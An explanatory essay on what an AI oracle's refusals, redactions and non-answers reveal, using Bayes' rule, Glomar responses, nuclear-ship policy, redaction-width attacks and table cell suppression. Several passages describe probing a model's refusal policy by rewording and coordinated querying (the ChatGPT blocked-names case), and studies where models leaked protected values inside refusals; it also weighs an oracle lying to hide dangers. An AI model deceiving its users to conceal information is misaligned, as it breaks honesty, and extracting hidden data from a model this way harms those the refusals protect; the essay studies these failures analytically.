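# What an AI oracle's refusals, redactions and non-answers give away

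## What a refusal tells the person who asked

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that acts only by answering questions, so it affects the world only through what people do with its answers. The appeal is that a system far more capable than its owners might still be useful to them without being free to act in the world itself. *Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper on using and controlling an oracle, calls restricting an AI to answering questions a narrow approach to the safety problem, and still finds considerable challenges in it.

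Some true answers are dangerous to give, but a person can also learn something from a refusal. If an oracle knows how to make a poison that nobody has thought of, its owners will want to keep the recipe secret, most obviously by having the oracle refuse to share it. But if it answers freely about a hundred chemicals and refuses to discuss the next one, the person asking has a reason to investigate that chemical. Intelligence agencies, mapmakers and database designers faced the same problem well before chatbots existed, because they too had to decline questions in front of people who could reason about why they declined.

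The questioner is whoever asks the oracle questions and draws conclusions from its replies, including refusals. The refusal policy is the rule that determines whether the oracle answers or refuses each question.

### Harm from pointing

The vocabulary for dangerous truths comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Bostrom sorts these hazards by the form the information takes, and three of the forms matter here. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could work out in detail without help. For example, showing that a nuclear bomb was possible helped whoever wanted to build the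 next one. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to an especially potent idea or piece of data, even one already in print.

Drawing attention to a danger can do harm because, as Bostrom put it, an adversary "faces a vast search task". There are countless ways to hurt people, and most of them work badly. Anyone who narrows the list helps the adversary, and defenders can do this by accident. If they talk mostly about viral attacks, they hint that viruses are more promising than explosives. The size of the hazard therefore depends on how little the adversary knew beforehand, and it is small if they already knew where to look.

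An open refusal creates an attention hazard without disclosing any data, and it can also create an idea hazard. If an oracle refuses only when it has a working answer, a refusal confirms that one exists, which may be what a discouraged researcher needed to know.

Bostrom also claimed that clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire, since an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. One book is weak evidence for "often". When a government successfully suppresses a book, it doesn't become a bestseller, so the famous failures are a poor guide to how often suppression fails, and his paper doesn't measure how common such harms are. The adversary's inference is still sound, however often suppression backfires.

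### The replies open to an oracle

When the answer to a question is dangerous, an oracle can answer fully, answer in part, say "I don't know", refuse openly, stay silent, or give a false answer.

A partial answer can show that something is missing, as a redacted document does with its black bars, or it can talk around the subject without mentioning the omission. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users respond to chatbot refusals, treats the second kind as a separate strategy, in which the reply offers general principles without actionable detail and never explicitly refuses. This hides the omission only until the questioner notices how thin the reply is. The study also distinguishes a bare refusal from one that gives a reason, such as that the information could enable harmful activities. Users may well find the explained refusal more courteous, but it is the worst of these options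 for anyone trying to hide where the dangerous answers are, because it rules out every innocent explanation for the refusal.

A refusal can have many innocent explanations. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), which sorted refusals in training data and language model outputs, distinguishes refusals due to inability from refusals on principle. Information hazards are one category of refusal on principle, alongside intellectual property and sexual content. "I don't know" belongs with inability. An oracle that says it only when ignorant is honest and reveals nothing about danger, but it needs another reply for dangerous questions. If it says "I don't know" when it does know the answer, it is telling a small lie.

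Writers discussed silence and outright lying long before AI. In *The Life of Samuel Johnson, LL.D*, Boswell reports asking Johnson in June 1784 whether the man who wrote Junius, a series of anonymous political letters, could justifiably deny it if asked. Johnson was unsure at first, then offered the argument that a man may withhold what the other has no right to ask, and that only "a flat denial" will keep the secret, since people will take silence, hesitation or evasion as "equivalent to a confession".

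Johnson's argument tacitly assumes that a man who had not written Junius would simply deny it. If innocent men commonly kept quiet too, silence would reveal very little. Johnson also saw a drawback to his remedy of denial, and asked whether Boswell would think as well of the author afterwards. Boswell himself agreed with those who allow no exceptions to truth, because each man would judge for himself when an exception applied and would find too many. An oracle is in a worse position than Junius because it has only its answers to offer. Once its users know that it lies about some things, they have to discount everything else it tells them.

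### Two kinds of leak

Refusals can fail in two different ways. One is a content leak, in which the questioner learns all or part of the withheld answer. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), a study of AI agents working with shared data, found that this can happen even when a model refuses. In one experiment, the models could already see a protected value, and adversarial tasks tried to draw it out. The value appeared in the final answer in 52 of 895 trials, and in 27 of those 52 the model declined the request but quoted the value in its refusal. Three of the nine configurations never leaked, and most of the leaks came from a few of the others, so the overall rate of about 6% is not a guide to any particular model. This kind of failure has a clear remedy, which is to leave the protected value out of the refusal.

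That remedy does not prevent a location leak, in which the questioner learns that a question or topic has a dangerous answer without learning the answer. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a legal assistant tuned to refuse questions about Company A's pending acquisition of Company B. Someone who asks whether A is buying B is refused, while the same question about Company C gets an ordinary reply. The assistant has revealed no price or date, but the questioner can already guess that a deal is coming. In the paper's experiments, language models trained to refuse questions about facts their makers wanted removed gave away those facts through their refusals.

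### The arithmetic

How much a questioner learns from a refusal depends on how often the oracle would have refused anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

P(hazard | refusal) = P(refusal | hazard) × P(hazard) / P(refusal)

The left side is the probability that a question has a dangerous answer, given that the oracle refused it. On the right, P(refusal | hazard) is the probability that the oracle refuses a question whose answer is dangerous. P(hazard) is the base rate, the share of all questions whose true answers are dangerous, and P(refusal) is the share of all questions that the oracle refuses. If the oracle refuses every question with a dangerous answer, P(refusal | hazard) is 1, and the formula simplifies to the base rate divided by the overall refusal rate.

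Suppose there are 1,000 possible questions, 100 in each of ten topics. Ten of the questions have dangerous answers, all in the same topic. The questioner knows these totals but not which topic it is. The base rate of dangerous answers is 1%.

Now suppose the oracle refuses the ten dangerous questions and answers the other 990, so that it releases no dangerous answer and withholds no harmless one. A single refusal then raises the probability of danger from 1% to 100%, because the overall refusal rate is also 1%, and 1 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 1.

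A refusal also gives away information about questions that nobody has asked yet. Before the refusal, each topic had a one in ten chance of being the dangerous one. Afterwards the questioner knows which it is and can drop the 900 questions in the other topics, which in Bostrom's terms removes nine-tenths of the adversary's search. Nine of the 99 questions left in the topic are dangerous, so each now has a probability of about 9%. Ordinary answers help the adversary too, because under this policy the oracle answers only harmless questions.

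### What makes the inference stronger

That jump to 100% assumes that the questioner knows the policy. Suppose the questioner doesn't, and believes that the oracle also refuses 5% of harmless questions for ordinary reasons such as copyright, prudishness or a misread word. By their estimate, the oracle refuses about 6% of all questions, which is the 1% that are dangerous plus 5% of the other 99%. A refusal then raises their estimate of the probability of danger to only about 17%.

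The questioner can remove most of this doubt by rewording the question, which will often get past an accidental refusal but not one caused by the subject. If accidental refusals were independent from one wording to the next, which is a generous assumption, a second refusal would raise the 17% to about 80%, and a third to nearly 99%.

Even someone with no idea which topic is dangerous can find it by asking more questions. Twenty questions picked at random from the dangerous topic have about a 90% chance of including at least one that the oracle refuses. A person working alone might have to ask twenty questions about each of the ten topics, or 200 in all, which an operator could notice. Ten people can get the same result by taking one topic each, asking twenty questions apiece and comparing notes.

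Over a weekend around the start of December 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* added two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, from the reporter's own tests. A forum thread, *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer*, gathered the findings into a list of six names. TechSpot reported that typing a name backwards and asking the program to print it from right to left made no difference. That fits the explanation in a report held by the AI Incident Database, that a hard-coded filter stopped the model's output before it reached the user. Willison (2024), in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, noted that the fault affected only the consumer apps. Programmers who used OpenAI's models directly saw nothing wrong, so anyone who could put the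 same question through both channels could tell that the block lay outside the model.

Within days, outsiders had worked out much of OpenAI's unpublished list of blocked names, but the refusals gave them only a loose idea of why those names were on it. Willison pointed out that several of the men had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. The clearest case is Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who, according to TechSpot, threatened to sue in 2023 over a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower. Others in the forum thread suspected requests under the European right to be forgotten, and proposed two different David Mayers as the person behind the first name. OpenAI then unblocked that name but did not explain the rest. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* described the change as the quiet fixing of a glitch. The filter on Hood's name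 was there to stop a falsehood, which is not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, but the questioners' method would have worked just as well if the filter had been hiding a dangerous truth.

An oracle that refuses all 1,000 questions releases nothing dangerous, tells no lies and doesn't reveal which questions are dangerous, but it is useless. An oracle that answers 990 questions truthfully and lies about the other ten is very useful until someone checks one of the lies. Subtler policies include cover refusals, where the oracle also refuses some harmless questions so that the dangerous ones don't stand out, and simulatable policies, where the questioner could have predicted every decision from what they already knew. The question is whether any refusal policy can withhold every dangerous answer, say nothing false, stay useful and hide which questions are dangerous.

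## Neither confirm nor deny: the CIA, the courts and the US Navy

In 1975 the CIA faced a small version of this problem, with one secret and one questioner. The previous summer, the ship Hughes Glomar Explorer had tried to raise a Soviet submarine that sank in 1968 and lay about three miles down in the Pacific. Bennett (2024) describes a claw-like vehicle that gripped a section of the hull and drew it towards the surface. The cover story was that the Glomar Explorer was a research ship belonging to one of Howard Hughes's companies.

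On 19 March 1975 the New York Times reported on its front page that the ship belonged to the CIA and had brought up part of the submarine but not its missiles. Unredacted (2012), a blog about declassified records, recounts that President Ford met his advisers the same day to discuss a response. William Colby, the CIA's director, was thinking of the U-2 affair of 1960, when an American admission about a spy plane left the Soviet leadership little choice but to react in public. Official silence was meant to avoid putting Moscow under that pressure again, not to hide the operation from readers of the Times.

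Newspapers then reported that the CIA had pressed editors to hold the story back. Harriet Phillippi, a journalist, requested all the Agency's records of those contacts under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which requires federal agencies to release records on request unless one of nine exemptions applies. If the CIA had refused in the ordinary way, it would have admitted that it had such records, and so that it had something to do with the ship. If it had the records and denied it, it would have been lying. Instead, it told her that government involvement could "neither be confirmed nor denied", and that whether the records existed was itself classified. American lawyers still call this a Glomar response.

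Phillippi sued and lost in the first court, where the judge relied on two sealed affidavits. On appeal she didn't dispute that the government may sometimes refuse to say whether it has records, but argued that it should have to defend the refusal in public. Judge Wright (1976), in *Harriet Ann Phillippi, Appellant, v. Central Intelligence Agency*, agreed. He compared her to someone refused permission to see a document saying whether the records existed. A judge can ordinarily read the withheld papers, but here the judge could examine only the agency's reasons. Wright therefore required the CIA first to file a public affidavit "explaining in as much detail as is possible" why it could not say whether the records existed. Phillippi could then challenge the explanation and seek further evidence about it before the judge considered anything secret. Judge MacKinnon dissented, arguing that Congress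 had already exempted the CIA from any law that would make it disclose what its staff do, so the agency need only cite the statute.

By then another part of the government was already giving the secret away. Wright noted that officials had first refused to confirm any connection with the ship, then had to back down because the government had released papers in a tax case in Los Angeles. Brent Scowcroft, Ford's national security adviser, maintained that only the government's ownership of the ship had come out, but the tax papers also described a "recovery program" under commercial cover. After Ford left office, the government dropped the Glomar response and argued about the contents of the records instead. This was more successful, and the appeals court ruled that the CIA need not release the records of its efforts to suppress the story, according to the Department of Justice's *FOIA Update*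 (1981). In a companion case, Judge Wilkey noted that other requesters had by then received almost two thousand pages about the ship.

### The same words either way

A Glomar response works only if the agency gives it whether or not the records exist. Suppose a requester thinks there is a 10% chance that the records exist. If the agency would send the same letter either way, Bayes' rule leaves the requester's estimate at 10%. Now suppose that, to save time, the agency admits to having nothing in half the cases where that is true, and gives the Glomar response in all other cases. The response then goes to everyone whose records exist and to half of those whose records don't, so receiving it raises the probability to about 18%. If the agency admits to having nothing every time that is true, receiving the response raises the probability to 100%.

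The rule is hard for anyone to follow, including private individuals, because people are most tempted to say they have nothing to hide when that is true. A disclaimer can't replace following the rule consistently. In *Greenspan vs USA* (2025), the FBI had told a requester that its "standard response" should not be taken to mean that records do, or do not, exist. An agency could print that sentence only on letters it sends when it has something to hide, so the disclaimer is useful only if the agency responds to harmless requests in the same way.

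The best illustration is the most recent major appeals ruling on the subject. In January 2020 the Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability, a campaign group, asked six agencies for records of any "upstreaming" or "unmasking" of 48 named current and former members of the congressional intelligence committees. Upstreaming is collecting a target's messages as they cross the backbone of the internet, and unmasking is restoring an American's name that analysts had blanked out of an intelligence report. All six agencies gave Glomar responses.

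Millett (2025), in *Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. DOJ*, relied on an example from the National Security Agency (NSA). Suppose an agency admits that it has no intelligence on Person A or Person B, but says it cannot respond about Person C. Anyone comparing the letters can conclude that C is or was a target, was in contact with one, or appeared in someone's intercepted messages. Adversaries also learn from the "no" answers that A's and B's communications were safe to use. Those answers make the agency's earlier refusals to comment more revealing too, since everyone they concerned now looks more like C.

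Both "yes" and "no" are sensitive answers for the NSA, because even a "no" exposes a gap in its coverage. But an oracle's answer about a harmless chemical endangers nobody, and the only reason to withhold it is to stop refusals about other chemicals from revealing that they are dangerous. This makes it harder to justify a blanket refusal to the person who asked about the harmless one.

The campaigners also argued that the agencies should at least have searched their files, since nobody can know that every record is secret without looking. The court rejected this. Millett reasoned that a search serves to support a disclosure or a withholding, and here the agency couldn't report the result without revealing the fact it was protecting. The ruling also removes a source of leaks, because an official who hasn't looked can't let the result affect the letter's wording or how long it takes to arrive.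 The agency bases its decision on the request and on the kinds of subject it protects, so a well-informed requester could often predict it, which makes the policy close to simulatable. However, without a search, nobody finds the documents that the agency could safely have released. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in its *Order List* (2026) for 23 February, so the ruling stands.

### When officials have already talked

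A response that leaves the requester's estimate unchanged protects nothing if the requester is already almost certain. American law has a narrow version of this idea, the official-acknowledgment exception. An agency that has officially disclosed a fact can no longer claim an exemption for it, and in a Glomar case that fact is whether records exist.

In the leading example, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the CIA in January 2010 for records about the use of drones by the Agency and the armed forces to kill particular people. The CIA gave a Glomar response, on the grounds that any answer would reveal whether it was involved in drone strikes or at least had "an intelligence interest" in them.

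The appeals court's 2013 opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency*, reviews officials' public statements, some made before the request and some after. President Obama had told a live internet forum that many of the strikes targeted al-Qaeda suspects along the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan. His counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, had said in a speech that the United States carried out such strikes and drew on the full range of its intelligence capabilities in deciding on them. The most damaging statement came from Leon Panetta, who as CIA director in 2009 had called the strikes in Pakistan "very precise" and "the only game in town" against al-Qaeda's leadership.

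None of them had mentioned any documents, but the judges inferred that the CIA had some. They found it implausible that an intelligence agency would have no interest in the strikes, or that its director had vouched for their precision when his agency had no documents on the subject. They said the CIA was asking them to endorse "a fiction of deniability that no reasonable person would regard as plausible". The CIA had also undercut its own position by admitting in a New York case, shortly after filing its brief, that it held some records.

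The ACLU's victory was limited. The CIA could no longer refuse to say whether it had records, but it could still argue for withholding all of them. In New York, it had proposed what it called a "no number, no list" response, in which it admits that records exist without saying how many there are or what they are. It has continued to use this response. The Department of Justice's *James Madison Project v. CIA* (2025) summarizes a ruling on one such response, to a request for the intelligence behind a January 2022 CIA assessment.

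Courts are much stricter about whose disclosures count than the arithmetic requires. EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013) contrasts the drone ruling with EPIC's own earlier defeat, in which widespread news reports of a partnership between Google and the NSA did not count as acknowledgment. The same thing happened to James Connell, a lawyer for a Guantánamo Bay prisoner, who asked in 2017 about the CIA's "operational control" of a detention facility there called Camp VII. The CIA produced three records, withheld a fourth and gave a Glomar response about any others. The D.C. Circuit (2024) upheld that response. Connell's petition to the Supreme Court, ACLU of the District of Columbia's *Connell v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2024), asked whether a judge may weigh any relevant evidence that records exist or only the agency's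 own acknowledgment. It claimed that another appeals court allows the broader approach.

Someone applying Bayes' rule would weigh all the evidence. The stricter rule still has some merit, as Colby had seen in 1975. A foreign government can ignore a newspaper story about its submarine, but it can't so easily ignore an announcement from Washington. This argument applies better to diplomatic embarrassment than to information hazards. If a newspaper prints a working recipe for a poison, the recipe works whether or not an official confirms it, and official silence can at most leave readers unsure whether it is worth trying.

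### The USS Buchanan

The US Navy had been using the same wording since the late 1950s, neither confirming nor denying that nuclear weapons were aboard any particular ship. An enemy who knew which ships carried them could concentrate on those. If the Navy denied that one ship had them, its silence about the next would suggest that the next one did, as with Persons A, B and C.

The policy also suited some of the governments that received these ships. Japan's stated principles ruled out nuclear weapons on its territory, but American warships called there regularly, an arrangement that required Tokyo to prefer not to know what they carried. Tokyo's position was that Washington would have to consult it before bringing in nuclear weapons, and that since Washington had not done so, there could be none.

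In July 1984, New Zealand elected a Labour government under David Lange that had promised to keep nuclear weapons out. The United States proposed a visit by the USS Buchanan, an ageing destroyer. The ship ran on oil, so nuclear propulsion was not at issue, and it probably had no nuclear weapons aboard. But it could fire an anti-submarine rocket that came in nuclear and conventional versions, and the US government would not say which it was carrying. New Zealand refused the visit in February 1985.

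If the Buchanan was carrying no nuclear weapons, the Navy could have got it into port by saying so. But the Navy would then have faced the same question about the next ship, in New Zealand and in every other country with a strong anti-nuclear movement, and people would have taken any refusal to answer as a yes. The United States kept to its rule of neither confirming nor denying. It cut back military cooperation and intelligence sharing with New Zealand, and in August 1986 it suspended its security obligations to the country under ANZUS, their defense treaty with Australia.

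The response protected the secret as its designers intended, because it left New Zealand's ministers believing, as they had before, that the ship was probably free of nuclear weapons. But the ministers had promised voters more certainty than that, and a response that is the same for every ship can never provide it. If a questioner needs near-certainty before acting, an answer that leaves their estimate unchanged amounts to a refusal.

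A change in the base rate, the share of American warships carrying nuclear weapons, eventually reopened New Zealand's ports to them. A 1987 New Zealand law lets the prime minister approve a warship's visit only if satisfied that it will carry no nuclear weapons, but does not require the visitor to declare anything. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships. The Navy still declined to discuss individual vessels, but other governments could learn most of what they needed to know from the announcement. In October 2016 Prime Minister John Key approved a visit by the destroyer USS Sampson without the United States having to break its rule of neither confirming nor denying. The ship arrived the following month, the first American warship to call in more than thirty years.

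### Silence about what has already leaked

The US Department of Energy, which protects the design secrets of American nuclear weapons, applies a related rule to secrets that have already leaked. People with access to classified nuclear information may not comment on the accuracy or classification of such information when it appears in public. The information stays classified even after a newspaper publishes it, and the Department treats even helping an outsider find the leaked material as a form of comment.

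Commenting on part of a published article would give away more than refusing to comment at all, though the refusal can look absurd when anyone can buy the newspaper. Suppose an article makes ten claims about the inside of a warhead, and a weapons designer writes in to correct the three that are wrong. Readers now have three corrections and seven claims that an expert has checked and let pass. Without the letter, they would have had to find out for themselves which claims to trust, perhaps by expensive experiment. Even saying that one paragraph is classified suggests that it is true, since the government has little reason to classify a mistake. Officials therefore have to stay silent about bad reporting as well as good. If an official laughs at a ridiculous bomb design one week and won't discuss a different one the next, readers can infer that the second is more plausible.

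The government broke the spirit of this rule in 1979. The Progressive, a small political magazine, sent the Department the draft of an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together without access to classified documents. The Department objected and offered to rewrite the sensitive parts. When the magazine refused, the government got a court order against publication. To get it, officials had to swear that passages in the article contained real design secrets, which no reader could have known from the draft alone. Other people then tried to reconstruct the same information. That September a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter about it from one of them, the government dropped the case, and Morland's article came out. Silence might not have kept the secret either, since Morland had already worked it out, but everybody could tell from the lawsuit that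 he was at least partly right.

The rule keeps the best-informed people out of public arguments about nuclear weapons, even when they could correct a harmful falsehood, and leaves those arguments to people who may know less.

### Who checks the response

Critics object that a response designed to look the same in every case will also look the same when an agency is hiding misconduct or avoiding work. The ACLU of the District of Columbia complains in *Connell v. CIA* that a Glomar response "completely defeats" a request. A requester who gets an ordinary refusal can usually demand an index of the withheld documents and dispute each withholding. After a Glomar response there is no index, and because the 2025 ruling confirmed that the agency doesn't have to search, perhaps nobody in the government knows what an index would contain.

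The agencies reply that the damage is cumulative. The NSA says that answers that look harmless one at a time would together reveal whom it watches and how, so it can't judge each request in isolation. The agencies can also point out that judges review "neither confirm nor deny" responses and that the agency bears the burden of proof.

The arithmetic supports the point about accumulation, but officials don't hold themselves to it. Panetta praised the results of drone strikes in public, and his agency then refused to confirm that it had any documents about them. In the 2025 case, the campaigners pointed out that the Director of National Intelligence's office had released a list in 2020 of officials who had asked to unmask Michael Flynn, a former national security adviser. The court replied, following its earlier rulings, that disclosing some information on a subject doesn't oblige the government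 to disclose the rest. That may be good law, but it lets the government disclose information when it finds that useful and still refuse other people's requests on the grounds that its refusals must be uniform.

Judicial review is also weaker than it sounds. The agency's explanation only has to be "logical or plausible", and judges defer to officials' predictions of harm to national security. The public affidavit that Wright demanded remains the requester's main tool. In August 2026, US Right to Know (2026), a group seeking CIA records on the origins of COVID-19, cited his ruling in asking a court to make the CIA file such an affidavit.

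Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, brought a broader challenge. It accused the Justice Department of having a policy of refusing to confirm or deny that it had records on investigations of public officials. The judge let the suit continue in March, finding that parts of the Department appeared to be acting inconsistently with the Freedom of Information Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ May Be Acting ‘Inconsistently’ on FOIA Matters, Judge Says* (2026). The two sides ended the case by agreement in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Justice Department, Watchdog End Investigations Records Lawsuit* (2026).

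### What the response still admits

A Glomar response doesn't reveal whether a record exists, but it does reveal that the agency would want to hide a record on that subject if it had one. How much that matters depends on how the agency chose the subject.

Revealing that a subject is sensitive sometimes matters very little. In its letter in *Pickering v. CIA* (2026), the CIA would neither confirm nor deny having records that revealed a classified association between the Agency and the person concerned. If the CIA gives that answer to everyone who asks about themselves, it reveals only that secret dealings with the CIA are sensitive, which is no surprise. Likewise, everybody knew that the United States had nuclear weapons at sea, so the Navy gave away nothing by treating their presence or absence on every one of its ships as secret.

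Phillippi's case was worse for the CIA. She had asked about a single vessel, which was supposed to be a commercial research ship. If that story had been true, the CIA could have been expected to say it had no connection with the ship. The agency also had no well-known practice of giving the same answer about ships it had no interest in. The original Glomar response therefore probably gave away more than any later one, because agencies have now spent fifty years giving the same answer to people about whom they may have no information.

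In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, ten have dangerous answers, and all ten are among the 100 questions on one topic. If the oracle neither confirms nor denies anything on that topic and answers everything else, a refusal raises the probability that a given question is dangerous from 1% to 10%, rather than to 100% as it would if the oracle refused only the dangerous questions. The refusals don't help the questioner tell which of the 100 are dangerous, but the oracle has to withhold 90 harmless answers. A single refusal also still reveals the topic, so the questioner can drop the other 900 questions just as before.

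## Blacked-out text, blurred maps and suppressed table cells

An agency reveals more by releasing a document with parts removed than by refusing the whole request. The CIA's letter to Harriet Phillippi gave no hint of how many records there might be or what was in them, but a redacted page shows how long the missing words were and which sentence they came from. Blurred maps and tables with missing figures have the same weakness, because the reader can see which part is hidden and study what surrounds it.

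### The width of a black bar

Most typefaces give different letters different widths. In Times New Roman an "m" is nearly three times as wide as an "i", so a bar wide enough for "Montgomery" can't be covering "Li". A reader with a list of possible names can cross off any that don't fit. But some words share a width, and Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2023), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, give "martian", "templar" and "mineral" as examples.

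They also found a clue in the spacing between letters, which PDF files can adjust by amounts too small to see. When Microsoft Word creates the file, the adjustments to the visible letters can depend on letters that somebody later deletes, so traces of the missing word survive outside the black bar.

The preprint, *Story Beyond the Eye* (Bland, Iyer and Levchenko, 2022), measures both effects on a list of about 150,000 American surnames. If every letter had the same width, as on a typewriter, a bar would reveal only the number of letters, leaving the equivalent of about 20,000 possible surnames on average. The varying letter widths of Times New Roman cut that to about 500, and the adjustments in older versions of Word cut it to about 30. Some surnames are also much more common than others, so a reader who guesses the most common one that fits the bar in one of these Word documents will be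 right more than half the time.

Those figures come from simulated redactions. To study real ones, Bland and colleagues examined about 48,000 released documents: responses to freedom of information requests, reports by government inspectors, historical papers from the Digital National Security Archive, and court filings found by searching for the word "redacted". Of the roughly 59,000 redactions in these documents, they identified 778 as vulnerable. That count is a minimum, because they tested only short redactions in files with Word's particular spacing.

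Only three of the 711 vulnerable redactions in the freedom of information documents led to a single name. In 382 cases no name on the researchers' list fitted, and in the median case among the rest, 494 did. The researchers also estimated that in about 17% of cases the method produced candidates even though the true name wasn't on their list. They therefore warn that it can rule names out but can't establish which name is missing. Someone who treats a match as proof could accuse the wrong person.

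The method works much better when the list of possibilities is short. The nine vulnerable redactions in the historical archive all hid nationalities. The researchers listed 509 nationalities, and for five of the nine redactions only one fitted. A reader who knows that a missing name belongs to a politician, or to somebody at a particular company, also has a shorter list to check. The researchers estimate that a typical Word document reveals enough about a redacted surname to pick one person out of 8,000.

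The rest of the sentence often narrows the hidden text to a short list of candidates. In a sample of 100 redactions, the researchers could tell from the surrounding text that 52 hid personal names. Another 17 hid numbers, which can't be worked out from the width of the redaction because nearly all fonts give every digit the same width.

A much cruder fault was covering a name with a black box without deleting the text underneath. The researchers searched about ten million court documents and found 6,541 such names in 710 files. Two of the eleven redaction programs they tested left the text in place this way, and the developers of both have since fixed the fault.

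To prevent the subtler leak, the researchers recommend the National Security Agency's practice of replacing the sensitive words in the original document with something meaningless, such as "REDACTED", before creating the PDF. Neither the gap nor the spacing around it then depends on the missing word. However, some agencies may not alter anything else on the page, because a redacted document is released partly to show that the rest is authentic. For them, the researchers advise removing the whole line, or enough neighboring words that a reader can't guess the missing ones. In the preprint, Bland and colleagues had also suggested rounding the gap to a fixed width and removing the spacing adjustments, though this would make the page look somewhat worse.

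### Israel and Turkey on Yandex Maps

In 2018 Matt Korda, a researcher at the Federation of American Scientists, found that the Russian service Yandex Maps had blurred specific sites in only two countries, Israel and Turkey. In the federation's *Widespread Blurring of Satellite Images Reveals Secret Facilities*, he described a list of over 300 buildings, airfields, ports, bunkers, barracks and other sites, some of them nuclear facilities. Korda thought the two governments had almost certainly asked for the blurring, since a Russian company was unlikely to do so much work unprompted.

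To find out what the blurs covered, he compared them with Google Earth, which showed the same places unblurred. Its pictures of Israel were fairly coarse because a 1997 American law limited their resolution, in practice to about two metres. That was still sharp enough to recognize a runway, and the blurs showed him where to look. As an independent check, he had four sites in Israel that he had previously located using radar interference and took to be Patriot missile batteries. Yandex had blurred all four.

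Korda claimed that the blurs gave away every significant military facility in both countries. Four out of four is rather thin support for that claim, but the blurring helped an adversary more the closer it came to being complete. If Yandex had blurred only half the bases, an adversary would still have had to search the rest of the map for the others. If it blurred all of them, the blurs are a full list of the bases, and the adversary can ignore the rest of the map. An oracle that refuses all its dangerous questions and no others likewise gives its users a list of the dangerous ones. The blurs also followed the outline of each site, so they revealed its size, much as a black bar reveals the length of a word.

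The blurs mostly revealed locations. Korda told an interviewer, in C4ISRNET's *blurry satellite photos of military bases reveal more than they hide* (2018), that many of the sites remained unidentified. He found the camouflaged ones the most interesting. Some munitions bunkers in the Negev desert seemed designed to be hard to spot from above, but a large shimmering blur in the sand made them easy to spot. A satellite photograph of such a bunker shows little of what is inside, so the secret most worth protecting was its presence.

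Malaysia took the opposite approach. According to Trajectory Magazine's *When Selective Blurring Backfires*, its government asked Google Earth not to blur any of its sensitive sites, because it expected blurs to reveal them. Anyone can look at a Malaysian base, but they have to find it first. This probably revealed little to other states, which have their own satellites, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Excessive Military Secrecy On Google Earth* notes. Leaving a dangerous recipe uncensored is much riskier, since somebody who comes across it by accident can use it.

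Yandex had tried a third approach in Syria, where it showed almost the entire country at very low resolution. This kept any one site from standing out, but Korda found the map nearly impossible to use for analysis.

### Figures that have to add up

If a row in a published table reads 20, hidden, 30, and its total is 65, the hidden figure is 15. The size of the gap is irrelevant here, because the reader can calculate the answer from the figures the agency published.

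The US Census Bureau prints a D in its business statistics in place of any figure that would let a reader estimate too closely what a single business had reported. The Bureau says this happens when very few businesses contribute to a figure, or when one or two large ones dominate it. If there are only two, each can subtract its own sales from the total and learn the other's. Hiding these sensitive figures is called primary suppression. The Bureau also hides some figures that would be harmless by themselves, so that readers can't recover the sensitive ones by subtraction. This is called complementary suppression.

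Suppose a table gives the sales of three kinds of business in three towns, and North has only one sawmill. Before any suppression, the table looks like this:

| | Bakeries | Sawmills | Garages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20 | 15 | 30 | 65 |
| South | 25 | 40 | 10 | 75 |
| East | 35 | 20 | 25 | 80 |
| Total | 80 | 75 | 65 | 220 |

The agency hides the 15, but the reader can recover it from the row, as before. So the agency also hides the 20 for North's bakeries. The row now shows only that the two hidden figures add up to 35. But the reader can go down the sawmill column instead, where 75 − 40 − 20 is 15. The agency therefore hides East's sawmills too. That still isn't enough, because the bakery column now gives North's bakeries as 80 − 25 − 35, or 20, and taking 20 from 35 leaves 15 again. The agency has to hide a fourth figure, for East's bakeries:

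| | Bakeries | Sawmills | Garages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | D | D | 30 | 65 |
| South | 25 | 40 | 10 | 75 |
| East | D | D | 25 | 80 |
| Total | 80 | 75 | 65 | 220 |

Readers can now tell from the published figures only that sales for North's sawmill were between 0 and 35. The agency has withheld four of the nine detailed figures, including three harmless ones, to protect the one that is sensitive.

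A larger table would lose a smaller share of its figures, but a single sensitive figure would still need at least three others hidden to protect it if the table gives a total for every row and column, because any row or column with a hidden figure must have at least two. The same hidden figures can protect several sensitive ones, so the agency can publish more by choosing them well, but the choice is difficult. According to *Predicting Complementary Cell Suppressions Given Primary Cell Suppression Conditions* (2016), a Census Bureau paper, even the order in which the program processes the sensitive figures affects the result.

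The National Institute of Statistical Sciences observes that many local, state and national bodies, particularly in public health, still hide only the sensitive figures, even though this usually gives inadequate protection.

Complementary suppression doesn't prevent a location leak in the Census Bureau's tables. The bureau prints the same letter D for both kinds of suppression, so a reader who knows that only one figure in the example is sensitive has four to choose from. But the bureau also publishes the number of businesses behind every figure, hidden or not, so the reader can see that North has one sawmill and work out which D protects it. This does little harm, because everyone in North knows about the sawmill and only its sales are confidential. The extra suppressions are there to stop a content leak, and a database that answers queries one at a time can refuse extra queries for the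 same purpose.

### What the Census Bureau does now

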